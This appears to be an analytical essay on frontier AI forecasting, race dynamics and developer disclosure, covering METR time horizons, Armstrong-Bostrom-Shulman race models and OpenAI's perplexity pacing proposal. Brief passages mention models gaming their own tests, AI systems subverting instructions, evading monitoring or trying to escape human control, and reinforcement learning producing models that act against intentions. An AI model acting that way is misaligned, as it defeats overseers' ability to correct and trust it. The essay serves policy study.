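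At that rate, the horizon would grow from GPT-5's level to about 15.5 hours in November 2026. METR reported up to 27 hours that month, though on a new set of tasks. Greenblatt had measured a doubling time of 135 days for 2025 but suspected that much of that speed came from a one-off jump. If he had extended the 135-day trend, he would have predicted about 25 hours. He seems to have overcorrected after overestimating progress in the first months of 2025.

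### Gaps in the public record

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, asks whether the public evidence can support forecasts with specific dates. He collected published measurements of 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, up to 12 August 2026.

Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Models like the AI Futures Project's depend on how capability rises with effective compute, and seven systems are very few for estimating that relationship. They are also close together in time. A line fitted to them doesn't show whether larger training runs, better methods or changes in testing produced the rise in time horizons.

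Which data are missing depends on whether a system is open-weight or closed. All 35 open-weight systems have compute estimates, but 19 of the 27 closed ones have none, including every closed model in the sample from 2026, and the newest closed models matter most for a forecast. METR horizons exist for 26 closed systems and no open-weight ones. An analyst can't assume that the missing compute figures resemble the known ones, because companies don't withhold them at random. Costa recommends repeatedly testing a fixed group of open-weight models, whose compute is easier to establish.

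The evidence also comes from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative findings in Costa's record, METR's time horizon programme produced 52, or 73.2%. By a standard measure of concentration, this is equivalent to 1.85 equally large sources. The 52 findings share tasks and scoring methods, so a flaw in either could distort them all in the same direction, and a reader might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

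Changes to the measuring instrument are a further problem. Costa compared two versions of METR's time horizon, 1.0 and 1.1, on seven models that had results on both. He fitted this line:

log₂(new horizon) = a + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon)

A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time would not change. With a slope of 1.206, each doubling on the old version becomes 1.206 doublings on the new one. A doubling time of 5.5 months would shrink to about 4.6 months even if the models stayed the same.

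In their April 2026 forecasts, Kokotajlo and colleagues cut their doubling times from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5, partly because the trend was faster on version 1.1. The new version may be the better measure, in which case their earlier forecast dates were too late. But some of the revision probably came from the switch to the new version rather than from faster AI progress.

The slope is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Costa calculates that seven models are enough to reliably detect a difference from 1 only if that difference is about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models.

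He chose systems partly because they had the records he needed, and he lists four that he knows he left out, so the 73.2% describes only his collection. A collection built around the ECI, which draws on dozens of benchmarks, would depend much less on METR. The sample is less likely to explain the lack of compute figures for new closed models, because Epoch AI's own list of large training runs has the same gap.

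### Errors that recur

Outsiders sometimes treat a lack of published training figures as evidence that companies have stopped building larger models, but it is poor evidence. In February 2026, after companies had stopped publishing these figures, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, though they stressed that they were extremely unsure. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview the next month, so its training run was probably finished or nearly finished when Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote. If Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ FLOP for that run is right, it was larger than even the highest estimate for GPT-4.5.

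Forecasters can also underestimate how much companies will disclose. Some survey respondents gave low forecasts for Cybench because they expected companies to withhold high cybersecurity scores, but the companies published them.

Another mistake is to treat spending as a measure of capability. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might bring very fast progress in 2025. Several runs much larger than GPT-4's took place, but none produced a very large jump in capability. Spending on the use of AI can mislead even more. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. A year of monthly doubling would be a 4,096-fold increase, and nobody thinks the researchers' output could rise nearly that much.

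Even spending figures need to be used carefully. Within a month of each other, Dina reported Anthropic's computing commitments as at least $518 billion, Tully as $630 billion and Mowshowitz as roughly $800 billion. Dina's figure comes from a draft and covers six partners, while Tully's covers seven contracts in the public filing. Estimates of Anthropic's chip count based on these totals would differ widely.

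Counting one source several times makes an estimate look better supported than it is. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues called the agreement among their three anchors "a somewhat encouraging sign about the robustness of our forecasts", although the anchors shared assumptions. Within three months, they moved their dates sharply, mainly because of one METR report. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's costs had a similar weakness, since every input came from one news outlet. It turned out well because that outlet's information was good.

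Dating progress by release can move an advance into the wrong year. Greenblatt counted o3 as a 2025 model because OpenAI released it to the public in April, though the company had announced it in December 2024. Counting it in 2024 would make progress look faster that year and slower in 2025, weakening the evidence that progress sped up in 2025. The survey's organisers instead dated o3 by its announcement, raising the starting score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% months before anyone outside OpenAI could use the model.

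Releases also reflect commercial choices. A reader on Redwood Research's site suggested that OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, so it revealed little about the company's best work. Greenblatt replied that he had revised his view mostly because of other evidence from that year. The reader's objection still had merit, because an unreleased OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad a month before GPT-5's release.

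### OpenAI and FrontierMath

An estimate can also lose its independence when the company being tested funds the test. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it. The next month, OpenAI announced that o3 had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI publicly acknowledged the funding only after that announcement. Some of the mathematicians who had written questions had not known about it.

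OpenAI had access to most of the questions and answers. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, but outsiders could not check this. When outsiders first read the benchmark's results, they didn't know about the arrangement, so they could not take it into account.

In January 2025, Epoch AI admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about its partnership with OpenAI. Its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. Epoch AI said that OpenAI owned the 300 questions OpenAI had commissioned, and that it would withhold the answers to a separate set of about 50 to check for unfair advantage.

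When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 that April, the model scored about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, OpenAI had probably allowed more computing per answer, and the two tests used different sets of questions, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the questions. But using OpenAI's own figure for o3 and Epoch AI's figures for rival models would have badly misled anyone comparing the companies.

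The response partly fixed the problem. Readers can now allow for OpenAI's access, and the withheld answers can be used to detect cheating. But the financial relationship remains, and a small institute that depends on commissions may find it hard to refuse a client's demand for secrecy.

The scorecards are not fully independent either. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, and the AI Futures Project helped write the survey analysis. They published the individual predictions and outcomes, so others can regrade them, but a grader still has to choose which predictions to count and how to average them.

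### Would outsiders get a clear warning?

In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people should not expect a clear signal before AGI arrives. He began with a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. People who were alone usually reported it, but people in groups often stayed put because nobody else was reacting. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone know it is socially acceptable to leave. He thought there might be plenty of signs that AGI was close, but none that would make it socially acceptable to react.

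Yudkowsky thought that even most insiders would be surprised when AGI arrived. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and flew two years later. The physicist Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction was only a remote possibility a few years before he built the first reactor. Yudkowsky argued that if the people doing the work can be so wrong, less well-informed people have little chance of estimating accurately. He added that experts judge how far off something is by how hard it seems with today's tools, although tomorrow's researchers will have better ones.

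Events since 2025 support part of this. Greenblatt moved his forecast dates later shortly before progress sped up. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about its cause. The olympiad result surprised many of OpenAI's own researchers.

Other evidence counts against him. Forecasters predicted most of 2025's benchmark scores fairly well, and simply extending the 2025 trend in time horizons would have come close to the November 2026 figure. At least one group of insiders also gave a date well in advance. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reports that Anthropic told the American government in March 2025 that it expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt was sceptical. That period has not ended, but METR found that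 AI could not yet make major contributions to model training by itself, which suggests that Anthropic's date was somewhat early.

Yudkowsky's examples are also selective. Wright and Fermi were too pessimistic, but plenty of inventors have promised breakthroughs that never came, and a fair test would include them. His argument is also hard to refute, because he can say that any warning that fails to persuade everyone was not a real alarm.

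The nearest thing to an alarm so far is Anthropic's statement to investors in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for dramatically faster research. The statement came from an insider, a false claim could have had serious consequences, and METR had examined the company's records. But Tadepalli disputes how much of the speed-up came from AI, and METR's redactions prevent others from settling the question. The statement warned outsiders but has not produced the general agreement that Yudkowsky meant by an alarm.

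His claim about insiders will remain unsettled until AGI arrives. If AI that outperforms the best experts at nearly everything appears before 2028, Lifland's November 2025 median of 2035 will be an error much like Wright's.

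## Deciding what to publish and what to ask developers to disclose

Anthropic's statement to investors also reached its competitors. If a rival's managers believed it, they might rush their next model or shorten its safety tests, and a forecast based on that rival's earlier pace would be wrong. An outside estimate of who is ahead can have the same effect, so a group that publishes one has to consider how developers will react as well as whether the numbers are right.

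### A race in which knowledge can add to the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which can fall anywhere between 0 and µ with equal probability.
- *µ* determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, cutting precautions helps a team more than skill does.
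- *s* is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. At 0, a team doesn't mind who builds a safe AI. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses the safety level s that is best for it given what the others do. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

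If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2 don't know any capabilities, even their own, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety from 1 to 0.99 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it would also add a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of winning safely by the same amount. The two effects cancel, so both teams choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

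Now suppose that both teams know both capabilities, and one leads by 0.3. If the leader stays completely safe, the other team can win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, and it prefers a 70% chance of success to certain defeat. The leader has to cut its own safety to prevent this. It is secure only at a safety level of 0.3, where its rival would need to abandon all precautions to catch up. The leader then wins with a 70% risk of disaster. In general:

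Leader's safety = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

The risk, averaged over every possible lead, is 42%. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for this case and three others.

| Case | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
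| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the danger is lowest when no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. They thought this was close to the situation in 2013, because teams knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers test their own models constantly, so publishing an outside estimate mostly moves them from the third column of the table to the fourth. That raises the risk in the first case, hardly changes it in the second and fourth, and reduces it in the third.

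Publication can help because a weak team that knows only its own capability takes big risks in case its rivals are weak too. With enmity between teams at e = 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of just 0.2. If everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader takes risks only when a rival is close behind. The model's case against publishing is therefore weaker than its main conclusion suggests, especially when developers aren't bitter enemies.

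### How later models qualify the result

In the original model, the slightest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead varies how decisive a small lead is, in a model of states competing over a dangerous military technology. Races were usually more dangerous when a small lead was more decisive. When capabilities were revealed, states competed less if they found they were far apart and harder if they found they were close. On this account, publishing a lag of four months could increase the risk, while publishing a lag of three years could reduce it.

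*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If that is right, an estimate that wrongly shows a laggard catching up could do more harm than one that wrongly shows it far behind.

The size of the gap also affects whether rivals can make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for leading are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow. Negotiators would need a credible estimate of the gap to know whether a pact could work.

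Forecast dates may matter as well as rankings. *To regulate or not* (2019) models developers who must complete a number of steps to reach their goal, and who move faster if they ignore safety. Whether safe or unsafe behaviour prevails depends partly on how many steps remain. A forecast that AGI is near could therefore change how developers behave even if it doesn't rank them.

These models also differ on who is harmed in a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues assume it harms every team equally, whereas *To regulate or not* puts the risk only on the developer that ignored safety. The difference affects whether warnings work. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), making a shared catastrophe larger doesn't deter anyone from racing, because a developer that holds back can still suffer from a rival's mistake.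 If so, publishing evidence of danger will not slow developers down unless it reaches someone who can restrain all of them.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating the race as unavoidable. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they seem. An estimate that a rival is speeding up could lead other developers to speed up too, even if the rival was only responding to an earlier estimate of the same kind.

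Nobody has tested any of these models on actual AI developers, and the risk percentages come from invented inputs. The models are useful for identifying which facts make publication dangerous, mainly a small gap and strong hostility, but not for estimating the size of the effect. They also leave out legislators and voters, who are the main audience for most groups that publish estimates.

### Reasons to publish anyway

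Rivals will form opinions of each other whether or not anyone publishes good estimates. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that one side's reasonable precaution can look like aggression to another, and that military planners, scientists and politicians in the same country may read the same uncertain evidence differently. A good estimate can correct exaggerated fears, such as those that followed news of DeepSeek's training cost in January 2025. For example, an official who feared that China's largest data centres rivalled America's could learn from Cottier and Bye that Huawei's Horinger site had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

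Honest estimates can also increase fear. The best Chinese models were only four to six months behind the leader in September 2026, which may be closer than many American officials had assumed. A group that tried to calm people by publishing only reassuring estimates would soon lose its credibility.

In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president said it was critical for policymakers to have reliable information about what people have observed from AI systems. If policymakers can't get that information from independent groups, they will have to rely on the developers, who have products to sell.

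In 2026, many people proposed that outside groups should audit developers' safety claims or verify their promises to slow down. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this is premature because nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Good scores on the companies' own tests might only mean that training taught the models to do well on them. If an evaluator reaches a conclusion from secret evidence, other experts can't criticise its reasoning, and the field can't develop a standard for later auditors to apply.

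*Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, includes a much more radical form of openness. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that each side could see roughly everything that any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. If one side disliked what the other was doing, the two would discuss it and might agree to ban it.

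Under *Plan A*, everyone knows everything, as in the worst case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, but the two sides also have a way to agree on limits. The teams in the model can only respond by racing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can obstruct the trust such agreements need. A small organisation can't create an agreement between governments by publishing, but its estimates could help the two sides negotiate one.

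### What METR wants developers to share

Outsiders can improve their estimates only so far without more information from developers. California, New York and the EU already require or encourage some disclosure, though much of it goes only to regulators. METR published a note in June 2025 on what companies should share. Its home page lists a later proposal for giving the public better information about loss-of-control risks, where people can no longer reliably correct or stop AI systems.

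PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary of the 2025 note, reports that METR wants more information about training processes and the capabilities of internal models, including ones the public can't use. This information would fill large gaps in outside estimates. For example, if developers reported dated scores for unreleased models, analysts would no longer have to guess those scores from release delays and leaks.

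METR acknowledges that disclosure could leak competitive information, and that a developer required to report every risk it finds has an incentive not to look. It therefore suggests that developers could share some information with the public and more sensitive details only with government bodies, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. This reduces leaks, but the incentive not to look remains even when reports are private. Requiring specific tests on a fixed schedule would make it harder for developers to avoid looking for risks.

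METR also wants to change when assessments happen. Most developers assess a model when they release it, but staff may have used it internally for months by then. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodically assessing the whole company is a much more promising way to address risks from misaligned models. Periodic assessments would also make it harder to hide a model by not releasing it.

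Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some measures confidentially and possibly publish only industry totals. Candidates include how companies divide their computing, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, and how far companies use AI for high-stakes decisions. An industry total would show the public whether automation was speeding up without revealing any one developer's progress to its rivals. But there are only about five frontier developers, so each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn a good deal about the others.

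### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In late November 2026, OpenAI published a measure that it had previously kept secret. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The calculation uses the probability p that it gave to the correct one:

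Log-perplexity = average of −ln(p) over all the tokens

A lower value means better prediction. Researchers also call this quantity *pre-training loss* because they usually measure it at the end of pre-training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives OpenAI's values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

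Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other metrics. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He admits that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors where it stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this.

The figures immediately helped outsiders. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68. At the recent rate, a developer would take about five or six months to reach that range from 0.76.

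The trend comes from only 13 models, which OpenAI tested on text from its own codebase. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so companies' scores may not be comparable. A developer's own trend is more informative than a ranking of developers by score.

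It is also unclear what a given score means in practice. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. So even with a precise limit of 0.70, nobody could show that a model scoring 0.71 was safe.

Anthropic replied within two weeks with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives the company's own loss curve and three objections to a limit based on loss. The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the recent progress in coding and reasoning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports the scores Kaplan used from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) gives the losses.

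| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Capability rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, about a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's earlier rate, while loss hardly changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable.

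Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game the measure by changing their training so that the loss gets worse but the model doesn't. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

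These objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed perplexity "and other measurements" and himself listed advances outside pre-training as a problem. Kaplan's examples also come from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's pre-training was improving slowly. Loss is now falling quickly again, so it may be a better guide to progress than it was then. Kaplan would keep loss and add measures of overall capability after training, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures have weaknesses too. For example, METR's AECI-based estimate of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with its assumptions.

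Larsen and colleagues conclude that a simple freeze on perplexity for a few months would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development.

The exchange also gave outsiders new facts. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that Anthropic's graphs include unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model is clearly ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Around the same time, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

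Greenblatt had guessed that Claude Mythos Preview was trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Unless that model was an exception to McCandlish's statement, the guess was at least ten times too high. The statement is unaudited, but it fits the evidence that recent progress has come largely from better methods. It also suggests that a rule covering only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP could miss some of the most capable models.

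### Choices for a small organisation

An organisation can publish its estimate as a range or a ranking. The ECI scores of September 2026, for example, were good enough to put six developers about four to six months behind the leader, but not to rank those six. A ranking would also give each company a particular rival to overtake. Clancy and Naugle (2026) suggest in *AI Sovereignty* that arms races between nations may follow once decisions focus on a rival's relative AI power, though their model is a causal diagram without data.

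In its Frontier Risk Report, METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess risk from the industry as a whole. The disadvantage is that readers can't tell which company is responsible for a problem. If one developer is much more dangerous than the others, an organisation should probably name it, at least to regulators.

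Delaying publication makes an estimate less useful both to competitors and as a warning. At a growth rate of 14 ECI points a year, a score published three months late is about 3.5 points out of date. A competitor would learn less from it about the developer's current position, but researchers could still use it to study the long-term trend. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, however, a warning delayed by three months would describe models with little more than half the current horizon. It therefore makes sense to delay technical details but publish evidence of urgent danger quickly.

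Showing a developer the draft can prevent embarrassing mistakes. Microsoft, for instance, could have corrected Epoch AI's error about the cooling equipment at Fairwater in minutes. But it also gives the company time to press for softer wording. METR acknowledges that in its pilot it challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant. A reasonable rule is that the developer may correct facts, but the safety organisation keeps control of the conclusions and tells readers that the company saw the draft.

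When deciding what to withhold, an organisation can ask whether a detail would help another developer build faster or only show how fast developers are moving. Reporting that a company's models are improving twice as fast as before informs the public, while revealing the training technique responsible mostly helps competitors. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers in this way. If an exact score could expose a confidential source, the organisation can publish a range instead. It should always disclose funding from a developer, as the dispute over FrontierMath showed.

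Readers also need to know when a report omits details. METR's Anthropic assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. An organisation that chooses to withhold details can do the same and state how much its estimate depends on those details.
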